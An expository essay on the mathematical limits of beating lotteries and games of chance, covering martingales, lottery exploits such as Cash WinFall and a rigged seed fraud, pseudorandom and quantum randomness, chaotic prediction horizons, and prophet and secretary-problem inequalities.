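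Choosing when to stop doesn't help either. A stopping rule may use everything that has happened so far, but not the results of future bets. If $T$ is the number of bets made before stopping, the optional stopping theorem states that $E[M_T] = M_0$ if at least one of these conditions holds:

- $T$ can never exceed some fixed number.
- The player is certain to stop eventually, and the fortune stays between fixed limits until then.
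- The average of $T$ is finite, and no single bet can change the fortune by more than a fixed amount.

A player who can never go into debt cannot gain on average under any stopping rule, even if none of these conditions holds.

The best-known system is to double the stake after every loss. On a fair coin at even money, the player stakes £1, then £2, then £4, and so on, stopping at the first win. That win recovers all the losses and leaves a profit of £1. With unlimited funds and time, the player makes this profit with probability 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the stakes and the possible debts have no limit.

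With £1,023, the player can afford ten bets. The player wins £1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses the whole £1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so the average gain is exactly zero. Red on a single-zero roulette wheel wins 18 times in 37, so ten losses in a row happen about once in 784 attempts, and the player loses about 31p per attempt on average.

### Sequences that no program can beat

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a stronger limit in 1939. If a player starts with £1, bets at fair odds and never borrows, the chance of *ever* reaching £$c$ is at most $1/c$. This is because a player who stops on reaching £$c$ has an average final fortune of at most £1, and that average is at least $c$ times the probability of reaching £$c$. So no system has more than a 1% chance of turning £1 into £100, even if the player bets forever.

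The probability that a given strategy wins without limit must therefore be below $1/c$ for every $c$, which makes it zero. All computer programs can be put in a single numbered list, and if each event in such a list has probability zero, the probability that any of them happens is also zero. So, with probability 1, no computable betting strategy will win without limit on an endless series of fair coin tosses.

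In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf defined what it means for a single infinite sequence to be random. A sequence fails his test if some program can describe sets of sequences that all contain it and have probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For example, an endless run of heads fails because it belongs to the set of sequences that start with one head, the set of those that start with two heads, and so on. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if no program can describe such sets for it.

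No computable betting strategy can win without limit on a Martin-Löf random sequence. By Ville's inequality, a strategy betting at fair odds has at most a 1/2 chance of ever turning £1 into £2, a 1/4 chance of reaching £4, a 1/8 chance of reaching £8, and so on. If a computable strategy reached all these amounts on some sequence, that sequence would fail a Martin-Löf test and so would not be random in this sense. The result covers computers of any speed, because "computable" puts no limit on time or memory. Over a finite number of bets, some programs will still come out ahead by luck.

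### Where calculation does help

Computation can't make a combination more likely to win, but it can raise the payout. When several tickets match all six numbers, they share the jackpot, so it pays to choose numbers that few other people pick. Many players use birthdays, which leaves numbers above 31 less popular. If $\lambda$ is the average number of other lines with the same combination, and players choose independently, a winner keeps on average a fraction

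$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

of the jackpot. With 15 million other lines in play, that is about 85% for a combination of average popularity, 49% for one that is five times as popular, and 97% for one that is a fifth as popular. For a £2 million Lotto jackpot, switching from an average combination to an unpopular one is worth about a penny per line.

A much larger gain is possible when a lottery's rules make tickets worth more than they cost. Cash WinFall, a Massachusetts game, had such rules. If the jackpot had reached about $2 million and nobody matched all six numbers, the money "rolled down" to tickets with fewer matches, according to HuffPost's *Massachusetts Cash WinFall Lottery Was Monopolized By Gamblers*. Players in those draws could therefore win money that earlier players had lost.

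James Harvey, a student at MIT, came across the game in January 2005 while looking for an independent study project. Within a few days he had worked out that players could make a profit, according to The Tech's *Inspector General’s Report on ‘MIT Group’* (2012). Over seven years, gambling syndicates spent $40 million on tickets and won an estimated $48 million, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall’s flaws* (2012). That is a return of about 20% before expenses and tax. Buying enough tickets was harder. UPI (2012) reported that lottery officials were willing to bend the rules so that the syndicates could buy hundreds of thousands of them.

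A roll-down doesn't always make a ticket profitable. Public Gaming lists the prizes that Camelot, then the UK operator, expected to pay when a Lotto jackpot rolled down. At those prizes, a £2 line in a roll-down draw would have been worth about £1.56.

Calculation also helps a player decide how much to stake on a favorable bet. John Kelly of Bell Labs published the standard formula in 1956. For a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $b$ pounds of profit per pound staked, the fraction of the player's fortune to stake is

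$$f = p - \frac{1-p}{b}.$$

This choice maximizes the long-run growth rate of the fortune, and the cautious player with logarithmic utility would make the same choice. If $f$ is zero or negative, the player should not bet.

If a coin lands heads 55% of the time and bets on heads pay even money, the formula gives $f = 0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$. A player who stakes 10% of their current money each time and wins 550 of 1,000 bets ends with about 150 times the starting amount. With the same 550 wins, staking 30% each time would turn £1 million into about 9p. The 30% stake has a higher average result, but that average depends on rare, enormous winnings.

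For lotteries, the formula gives tiny stakes even when a ticket is worth more than its price. A £2 ticket with a single prize of £120 million and the Lotto jackpot odds would be worth £2.66 on average, yet a player would need about £360 million for the Kelly stake to cover one ticket. Cash WinFall was a better opportunity because the roll-down put money into smaller prizes, which a buyer of many thousands of tickets could expect to win regularly.

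### Twenty-seven tickets

A player can guarantee some kind of win in UK Lotto. Cushing and Stewart (2023), in *Applying constraint programming to minimal lottery designs*, found a set of 27 tickets in which at least one always matches two or more of the six numbers drawn, and proved that no set of 26 can do this.

The idea is easier to see in a lottery that draws 3 numbers from 7, an example that *On the Lottery Problem* (2024) also uses. If we split the numbers into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 7, at least two of the three numbers drawn must fall in the same group. Some ticket will therefore match at least two drawn numbers if every pair within a group appears on a ticket. The four tickets 1-2-3, 4-5-6, 4-5-7 and 4-6-7 cover all these pairs.

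For UK Lotto, Cushing and Stewart split the 59 numbers into five groups of 8, 9, 14, 14 and 14. Since six numbers are drawn, at least two must fall in the same group. Covering every pair within the groups takes 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7 tickets, respectively.

Cushing and Stewart arrange each group of 14 numbers on the Fano plane, a geometric figure with seven points and seven lines, by putting two numbers on each point. Each line contains three points, so it gives a ticket of six numbers. Any two points lie on a common line, so any two of the 14 numbers appear together on at least one of the seven tickets.

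Proving that 26 tickets are too few was much harder. A set of tickets fails if there are six numbers of which no two appear on the same ticket, because a draw of those six would match at most one number on each ticket. Checking every possible set of tickets is impractical. In a lottery with 70 balls, ruling out 34 tickets that way would mean examining about $3.4 \times 10^{237}$ cases. Cushing and Stewart instead had a program search for arrangements around a well-chosen group of numbers that never share a ticket. The main program took about two minutes to settle all lotteries with 30 to 70 balls, although one preliminary calculation took about six hours.

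The 27 tickets cost £54. Under the 2026 rules, they guarantee at least £1 in each of the two rounds, or £2 in total. Their average return is at most about £22, the same as for any other 27 lines if we ignore jackpot sharing. Even 27 lines picked at random would match two or more numbers in about 95% of rounds, so the design removes only a small risk of winning nothing.

Cushing and Stewart tried their tickets in the draw of 1 July 2023. Three tickets each matched two numbers, which at that time earned three free Lucky Dips. None of those won anything, so Cushing and Stewart lost the full £54. The same tickets would have won £1,810 ten days earlier.

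### Buying nearly every combination

Buying every combination in a lottery guarantees a winning ticket. Lotto Texas draws 6 numbers from 54, which gives 25,827,165 combinations at $1 each. In April 2023 a group bought nearly every combination and won a jackpot advertised at $95 million, worth about $58 million in immediate cash.

A laptop can list all the combinations in seconds. The group's advantage was having about $26 million to spend and a way to print the tickets before the draw. It still risked having to share the jackpot if another player had also picked the winning numbers. Sharing with one other winner would have left the group about $29 million, barely more than the tickets cost. With two other winners, its share would have been about $19 million, and it would probably have lost money even with the smaller prizes.

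Vasquez (2026) reported in *Former Texas Lottery chief heads to court* that the purchase led to investigations, scrutiny of the courier companies that buy tickets for customers, and the abolition of the state's lottery agency. In August 2026, prosecutors in Travis County announced further indictments of both the abolished commission and its former executive director on charges of abusing their official positions, according to *Former Texas Lottery Commission, director face new indictments in Travis County* (Evans, 2026). An indictment is a formal accusation, not a finding of guilt.

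The Texas lottery may not survive. *Texas Senator Moves to Abolish State Lottery After $95M Case* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that state senator Bob Hall has filed a bill to abolish it. A second bill would allow only games without drawings, according to *Texas bills would end the lottery or ban drawing games* (Ardary, 2026). Both bills are for the legislative session that begins in 2027.

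## Could a strong enough predictor remove the chance itself?

The theorems about fair lotteries assume that nothing before the draw gives any information about the result. Many processes that people treat as random don't meet this assumption. A computer's random numbers are usually computed from a short starting value, and a tossed coin obeys the laws of motion. The odds in such cases partly reflect what the player doesn't know, so a better-equipped player could improve on them. Which equipment would help depends on why the process is hard to predict.

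| Process | Obstacle to prediction | Would more computation help? | Would better measurement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pseudorandom generator | The starting value is secret | Yes, often cheaply | Only by exposing the starting value |
| Cryptographic generator | Finding the starting value takes too long | Only with a new method or an absurdly long search | Only by exposing the starting value |
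| Coins, roulette, pinball, weather | Small measurement errors grow | Up to a point | Yes, with diminishing returns |
| Quantum measurement | No known fact settles the result in advance | No | No, if quantum theory is right |

### Random numbers from a formula

A pseudorandom number generator starts with a number called the seed and applies a fixed rule repeatedly. A toy version might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. The list looks haphazard, but anyone who knows the rule and sees the 6 can calculate every number that follows.

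Practical generators hide more of their internal state. The Mersenne Twister, a common one, keeps 19,937 bits and releases 32 at a time, but 624 consecutive full outputs are enough to reconstruct the state. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, wrote a program that predicted which numbers a keno game's generator would select.

Hot Lotto, a US lottery game, also used the Mersenne Twister. Its seed came from a Geiger counter measuring radiation from the isotope americium-241. The magazine Artful Living, in an account published with The New York Times, describes how Eddie Tipton bypassed the counter. Tipton wrote software for the association that ran the game and later became its information security director. He added a few lines of code that checked the date. If the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also May 27, November 23 or December 29 of a non-leap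 year, the program ignored the Geiger counter and used a predetermined seed.

On those dates the number of possible results dropped from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Tipton set a test computer to the date and time of the coming draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. Before a Colorado draw in 2005 that used the same software, he gave his brother a legal pad with about 35 combinations on each sheet and told him to play them all. Investigators later reran a generator recovered from Wisconsin and got the same winning numbers, according to ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*. The Daily Hampshire Gazette (2017) reported that Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and told the court that the code let him "technically predict winning numbers".

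The fraud required access to the code but very little computing power. An outsider studying honest draws would have had a much harder time, because each result reveals only about 23 bits of information. Even if the lottery had never changed the seed, the outsider would have needed more than 850 draws to determine the Mersenne Twister's full state.

### A seed taken from the clock

A second case shows how few possibilities can lie behind numbers that look random. ECDSA is a widely used digital signature standard, and the definitions of its standard curves include 20-byte seeds. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency supplied these seeds without explanation. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence like "Bob and Jerry rule". Some people suspected that the agency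 had picked seeds that gave it a backdoor.

In October 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude found the real source of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves in under half an hour. Someone had fed the computer's clock, which counts whole seconds, into an ordinary pseudorandom number generator, drand48, and tried successive 20-byte outputs until one gave an acceptable curve. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes reproducing the result with his own program. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

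There are about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ possible 20-byte seeds, but 1997 and 1998 together contain only 63 million seconds. Trying the first 6,000 candidates from each of those seconds takes about 8 trillion steps, or a few hours on one ordinary processor core. So the computation was feasible for many years before anyone did it, but people had been searching for a sentence and had not guessed the right method.

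The discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen freely among all those seconds and the first 16 usable candidates from each, it would have had about a billion options, or roughly 30 bits of freedom. The known technique for planting a hidden weakness needed 70. The discovery doesn't help anyone forge a signature, since the seeds were already public and each user's secret key comes from elsewhere. About half of the seeds that pass every known test never appeared in the standard, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

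### Generators built to resist prediction

A cryptographic generator has to meet a stricter standard. No efficient program should be able to tell its output from fair coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a more intuitive requirement, that no efficient program can predict the next bit with noticeably more than 50% accuracy.

The seed must be long and unpredictable. With 256 random bits, there are about $10^{77}$ possible seeds. A machine that tested a billion billion seeds per second would need more than $10^{51}$ years on average to find the right one. A large enough computer would still find it eventually, given enough output to recognize the right seed, so the security depends on limits to computation and not on real randomness in the output.

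A clever attack might also avoid the long search, and nobody has proved that this is impossible. The assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 that cryptographic generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If P equaled NP, neither would exist, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed seed produces the observed output. A proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that they exist, because it would only show that some instances are hard, and a generator needs nearly all of its seeds to be hard to find.

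For now, the evidence that these systems are secure is mostly that skilled people have tried to break them and failed, so confidence in them has to be revised when attackers improve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that AI had helped find improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, a cipher that many random number generators use as a component. The HAWK attack significantly weakens the scheme. The AES attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and needs an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026), so it does not endanger AES-based generators.

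### How errors grow

Physical processes such as dice and pinball have no seed to steal. Their obstacle is often chaos, which means that two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If $\delta_0$ is the error in the first measurement, the error after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

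$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Each tenfold improvement in precision adds the same amount, $(\ln 10)/\lambda$, to the horizon. The first few improvements might be easy, but going from a thousandth of a millimeter to a ten-thousandth extends the horizon no further than going from a centimeter to a millimeter.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a rule that squares the current value and subtracts 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the values run −1.65, 0.82 and so on without repeating. If the rule gives an object's position in meters once per second, and the starting position is off by about the width of an atom, forecasts stay accurate for 49 seconds. Making the measurement a million times more precise extends that to 74 seconds. Reducing the error to the Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ meters, only roughly triples the original 49 seconds.

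The limit here is measurement, not computing power. By the figures just given, each step uses up about 0.8 bits of precision, so a program that knows the starting value exactly can calculate 1,000 steps by carrying about 800 extra bits. Any laptop can do that, but nobody can measure a physical object to 800 bits.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out the same limit for a simplified pinball machine. Three round disks of radius $R$ stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least $L$ between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction or loss of speed. Let $b$ be the distance by which the ball's path misses the center of a disk. If $\theta$ is the angle at which it strikes, then

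$$b = R\sin\theta, \qquad db = R\cos\theta\, d\theta.$$

Now compare two paths that differ by a tiny distance $db$. The bounce turns the ball by $2\theta$, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of $2\,d\theta$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least

$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\, db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\, db$$

apart. With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error of one atom's width, $10^{-10}$ meters, becomes $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ meters after 12 bounces. That is 2.4 cm, slightly more than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the center of a disk might miss it altogether.

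| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| 1 atom's width | 11.9 |

Most of the simplifications make the ball easier to predict than a real one. The calculation assumes that the disks are perfectly round, the board is flat, and the ball's initial velocity is known exactly. It also ignores differences in direction left over from earlier bounces. When these are included, the error for a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks grows about 6.9-fold with each bounce, which cuts the limit to about 10 bounces.

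One assumption, however, understates how many bounces could be predicted in principle. Heninger treats an atom's width as a fundamental limit, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. But for a ball of about 80 grams, that principle alone would allow a position error as small as $10^{-17}$ meters. At that precision, the fivefold rule gives about 22 bounces. The limit of 12 is therefore a practical one, set by rough surfaces and vibrating atoms, and not a law of physics. Heninger's broader conclusion still holds, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

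The result applies to a ball that nobody touches after launch. As Heninger points out, professional players catch the ball on the flippers and send it along predictable routes, so they rarely need to forecast a long series of bounces. Each catch also lets them start again with a small error.

### Roulette wheels and coins

Some games of chance end before the errors grow much. Casinos usually accept roulette bets for a while after the ball is in motion, when its path already contains information about where it will land. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, modeled the ball and the wheel and found that measuring their initial position, velocity and acceleration was enough to profit. On a casino-grade European wheel, they demonstrated an expected return of at least 18%, compared with −2.7% for a random bet.

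The later bounces still scatter the ball, but the player only needs to know which part of the wheel to favor, not the exact pocket. A winning bet on one number returns 36 times the stake, so an 18% profit requires raising the chance of winning from the usual 1 in 37 to $1.18/36$, or about 1 in 30.5.

Seeing which side of a coin faces up before a toss gives a predictor a small advantage. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery predicted in 2007 that a tossed coin would land on the side it started on about 51% of the time, because people make it wobble, which keeps the starting side facing up slightly longer. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested this with 48 people and 350,757 flips, most of them on video. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so the bet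 is fair if the starting side is hidden.

At even money, always betting on the starting side would earn about 1.5 cents per dollar. A player would need roughly 11,000 flips to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The bias shrank as people practiced, and it varied widely between people. One person's coins landed on the starting side 60% of the time and another's 49%, so knowing who is tossing could improve a prediction more than a better model of the coin would.

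In both games, the timing of the bet matters as much as the physics. In the three-roll die game, the player must decide whether to keep a 4 before anyone throws the next die, so a high-speed camera would have no throw to film. To predict the roll, a machine would have to predict how the thrower's hand will move, which is a much harder problem.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather may be even less forgiving than the logarithmic rule. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Measuring ever finer detail then buys ever less time. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddy that forecasters can measure gains only about 63% as much time as the previous halving. If the first halving gained a day, an endless series of them would gain

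$$1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7 \text{ days}.$$

On this account, prediction has a finite horizon no matter how good the instruments are. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites 2019 research that puts that horizon at 15 to 16 days for local weather.

One experiment suggests that two weeks may not be a hard limit on useful weather forecasts. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions fed to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts fit what later happened. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. No forecaster could have made them at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also probably corrected flaws in the model instead of errors in the measurements.

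Shorter-range forecasts are still improving. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's "AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots" (November 2026). This gain is consistent with a limit of two weeks or more, but it shows that forecasters had not yet extracted all the information about the next few days from the available measurements.

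### Quantum events

Quantum theory gives the probability that a nucleus of the americium in the Hot Lotto machine will decay in the next second, but it doesn't identify any earlier fact from which anyone could calculate the moment of decay. Perhaps such a fact exists and physicists haven't found it. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large family of theories that propose such facts.

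In a game that illustrates the idea, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. A referee gives each of them a randomly chosen 0 or 1, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. If they fix all their answers in advance, they can win at most three of the four cases, or 75% on average. To win the three cases that call for a match, Alice must give the same answer to 0 and to 1, and so must Bob. Their answers then also match when both receive a 1, so they lose that case. Choosing among such plans at random doesn't raise that average.

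If Alice and Bob each measure one of a pair of entangled particles and answer with the result, quantum theory predicts they can win about 85% of the time. In 2015, a team in Delft played an equivalent game with electrons 1.3 kilometers apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. Other experiments that year beat the 75% limit with much stronger statistical evidence.

If the referee's choices are independent of any instructions the particles carry, these tests rule out the idea that such instructions fix each particle's result regardless of the distant measurement. They don't rule out determinism. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions, and the wave that guides them lets distant events affect each other instantly. Superdeterminism drops the assumption that the referee's choices are independent. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in some branch of a universe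 that evolves deterministically.

Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *No Extension of Quantum Theory Can Have Improved Predictive Power*, proved that no additional information available before a measurement can improve on quantum theory's probabilities. They assume that those probabilities are correct and that experimenters can choose measurements freely, meaning that each choice is independent of everything outside its own future, including any hidden variables. Bohmian mechanics violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't refute it. But in the standard form of Bohmian mechanics, nobody inside the universe can learn the particles' positions well enough to beat the quantum odds. In many-worlds, even a complete description of all the branches wouldn't tell an observer which result she is about to see. A gambler therefore gets the same odds under both interpretations, even though both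 describe a deterministic universe.

Physicists now use quantum effects to produce certified random numbers. In 2025 a group led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado reported on a public service that runs Bell tests and extracts random bits from the results. In its first 40 days, the service published 512 bits in each of 7,434 successful attempts out of 7,454. Even users who don't trust the equipment can conclude from a high enough winning rate in the Bell tests that no fixed plan could have produced the results.

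A team from JPMorganChase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several research institutions used another method the same year. They sent challenges to a 56-qubit quantum computer, which had to answer faster than any known classical method could, and checked a sample of the answers on supercomputers. They certified 71,313 bits of randomness. This certificate depends on an unproved assumption about how hard the challenges are for classical computers, so a better algorithm could undermine it. The Bell-test certificate does not have this weakness, because Alice and Bob cannot exceed 75% with prearranged answers however much they compute.

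### Questions that no predictor can answer

Even in a fully deterministic universe with perfect measurements, some predictions are impossible for logical reasons. Wolpert (2008), in *Physical Limits of Inference*, defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a computer making a forecast or a person reading an instrument. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some way of setting it up guarantees a correct answer.

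The quantity can also be the device's own answer, as when the device is asked, "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer was not no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer was no. So every device fails on at least one quantity, regardless of its speed or the laws of physics. Wolpert also shows that two devices cannot both be able to infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. Otherwise, someone could set the first to copy the second's answer and the second to give the opposite of the first's, which is a contradiction. Neither result rules out a device that predicts every roll of a die, as long as the roll doesn't depend on the prediction.

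A similar argument shows that programs that learn to predict sequences have limits. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers any program that reads a series of 0s and 1s and always gives a guess for the next one. If we run the program at each step and write down the opposite of its guess, we get a sequence that a computer can generate but the program gets wrong at every term.

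For example, take a program that guesses whichever digit has appeared more often so far and guesses 0 in a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence that defeats it starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next term is 0, which makes a tie again. The sequence therefore alternates between 1 and 0, a pattern that is easy to predict. A better program would handle that sequence but would have its own counterexample. Legg also proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex, so no simple program can learn them all.

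## How much is lost by not seeing future draws?

Suppose the draws are unpredictable, the player knows their exact odds, and computation is unlimited. The player's only remaining handicap is that the draws arrive one at a time and every choice is final. In the three-roll die game this handicap was small, since the optimal policy earned 94% of the prophet's average. It can be much larger in other games, but for a wide class of them some policy averages at least half of what the prophet does.

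### Half of the prophet's average

A seller offers a house to $n$ buyers, who visit in a known order. Their offers $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent and never negative. The seller knows the distribution of each offer but learns its amount only when the buyer makes it, and a refused buyer doesn't come back. A prophet sees all the offers in advance and takes the largest, $M$. In *Semiamarts and finite values*, Krengel and Sucheston (1977) published the first prophet inequality, as guarantees for such problems are now called. D. J. H. Garling often gets the credit for the exact constant of one half.

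As in the die game, backward induction gives the optimal policy, which is to accept an offer if it is at least as large as the average that optimal play would earn from the remaining buyers. With three offers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller should accept at least 0.625 from the first buyer, at least 0.5 from the second, and anything from the third. This earns 0.695 on average, compared with 0.75 for the prophet. The calculation takes polynomial time, as Sun, Tang and Wang (2025) note in *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities*, so the whole difference comes from not knowing the later offers.

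A cruder policy is enough to prove the guarantee. The seller sets a single price $\tau$ and accepts the first offer above it. *Comparison of Threshold Stop Rules and Maximum for Independent Nonnegative Random Variables* (Samuel-Cahn, 1984) showed that the median of $M$ works as the price. The following proof is from *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality* (Zhang, 2026) and does not cover ties.

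Let $p$ be the probability that at least one offer exceeds $\tau$. The seller's income consists of the price $\tau$, which she collects with probability $p$, and any surplus above it. She is still waiting when buyer $i$ arrives unless an earlier offer exceeded $\tau$. The probability that she is still waiting is at least $1-p$, the probability that no offer at all exceeds $\tau$, and it is independent of $X_i$. Writing $(x)^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, her average income is therefore at least

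$$p\tau + (1-p)\sum_i E[(X_i-\tau)^+] \;\geq\; p\tau + (1-p)\,(E[M]-\tau).$$

The second step holds because the surplus of the largest offer is one of the terms in the sum. If $\tau$ is the median of $M$, then $p = \tfrac12$, the two terms in $\tau$ cancel, and $\tfrac12 E[M]$ remains. Setting $\tau = \tfrac12 E[M]$ gives the same bound for any $p$.

These single prices often do better than the guarantee. In the three-offer example, the median price earns about 60% of the prophet's average, the half-mean price about 87%, and the optimal policy 93%.

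No policy can guarantee more than half in general. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second is $1/\varepsilon$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise 0. Accepting the first offer earns 1. Waiting earns $\varepsilon \times 1/\varepsilon = 1$ on average. The prophet waits only when the large offer is coming, and earns

$$\varepsilon \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon)\times 1 = 2-\varepsilon.$$

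If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the prophet averages 1.99. In 99 games out of 100 the prophet also collects 1, so all of the advantage comes from the one game in which the second offer is 100. Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings the seller's share as close to one half as we like.

Other assumptions limit the loss further. If all offers come from the same known distribution, the optimal policy earns at least about 74.5% of the prophet's average, according to *Computational Hardness of Online Stochastic Matching* (Teng and Yang, 2026). If every offer lies between 0 and 1, the prophet's average exceeds the optimal policy's by at most 1/4. Hill and Kertz showed this in 1981, and *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (2026) derives it in a new way. A sure offer of 1/2 followed by an offer equally likely to be 0 or 1 reaches this limit, because the seller averages 0.5 and the prophet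 0.75.

The guarantee of one half depends on the offers being independent. Consider a player who starts with $1 and may bet all their money on each of up to ten fair coin tosses, doubling it on heads and losing it on tails. By the optional stopping theorem, the player averages exactly $1 under any stopping rule. A prophet who knows when the first tail will come stops just before it and averages $6. Each additional toss allowed raises the prophet's average by 50 cents while the player's stays at $1, so the player can't be guaranteed any fixed fraction of the prophet's average.

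### The 37% rule

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews $n$ candidates in random order without knowing the distribution of their values. The employer can only rank each candidate against those already interviewed, and must hire or reject each one on the spot. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all $n$.

A candidate who isn't the best so far is never worth hiring. If candidate $i$ is the best so far, the chance that she is the best overall is $i/n$, which rises with each interview. The chance of success from waiting can only fall, because fewer candidates remain. The optimal policy is therefore to reject the first $k$ candidates and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before her.

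This policy succeeds if the best candidate is in some position $i$ after $k$ and the employer hasn't already hired someone else. The first condition has probability $1/n$ for each position. The second requires that the best of the first $i-1$ candidates be among the $k$ rejected at the start, which has probability $k/(i-1)$. Adding up the positions gives

$$P(k) = \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{i-1} \;\approx\; x\ln\frac{1}{x}, \qquad x = \frac{k}{n},$$

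where the approximation is for large $n$. Its derivative, $\ln(1/x) - 1$, is zero at $x = 1/e \approx 0.368$, where $e \approx 2.718$ is the base of natural logarithms. The employer should reject about the first 37% of candidates, and then succeeds with probability $1/e$, which is also about 37%.

With ten candidates, the best policy rejects the first three and succeeds 39.9% of the time. With a thousand, it still succeeds about 36.8% of the time, whereas hiring at random would succeed once in a thousand attempts. A prophet would always succeed. For long lists, the policy fails about 37% of the time because the best candidate was among those rejected at the start, and about 26% of the time because the employer hires someone else before reaching the best candidate.

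Knowing the distribution of the candidates' quality improves the odds considerably. Suppose two candidates each have a test score that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer's best policy is to hire the first if her score is above 0.5 and the second otherwise, which finds the better candidate 75% of the time. Without scores, no policy does better than 50%. John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller calculated in 1966 that the success rate for long lists is about 58% if all scores come from one known distribution. If the scores come from different known distributions, the success rate falls back to $1/e$ in the worst case.

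The improvement is even larger if the employer wants a high average score rather than the best candidate. When scores come from a single distribution, the best possible guarantee is $1/e$ (about 37%) of the prophet's average if the employer doesn't know the distribution, and 74.5% if she does.

### Prophets and philosophers

So far the optimal policy has been easy to find. When there are several items to allocate, a third kind of player becomes relevant, one who can't see the future but has unlimited time to compute and so follows the optimal policy. Braverman, Derakhshan and colleagues (2024) call this player a philosopher in *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling*.

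*Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) studies how to assign taxis to passengers. All the taxis are available at the start, and each makes one trip. The dispatcher knows the order in which passengers might appear, each passenger's probability of appearing, and the profit from each taxi that could serve them. When a passenger appears, the dispatcher must assign a free taxi or turn the passenger away.

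For example, suppose the first passenger is certain to appear and is worth $10 with taxi A or $8 with taxi B. A second passenger, who appears half the time, is worth $12, but only taxi A can serve him. A greedy dispatcher sends taxi A to the first passenger and earns $10. The philosopher sends taxi B to keep taxi A free for the second passenger, which earns $8 + \tfrac12 \times 12 = 14$ dollars on average. The prophet sends taxi B only if the second passenger is coming, and averages $\tfrac12 \times 20 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 15$ dollars. The greedy dispatcher earns $5 less than the prophet on average, with $4 of the gap due to poor planning and $1 due to not seeing the future.

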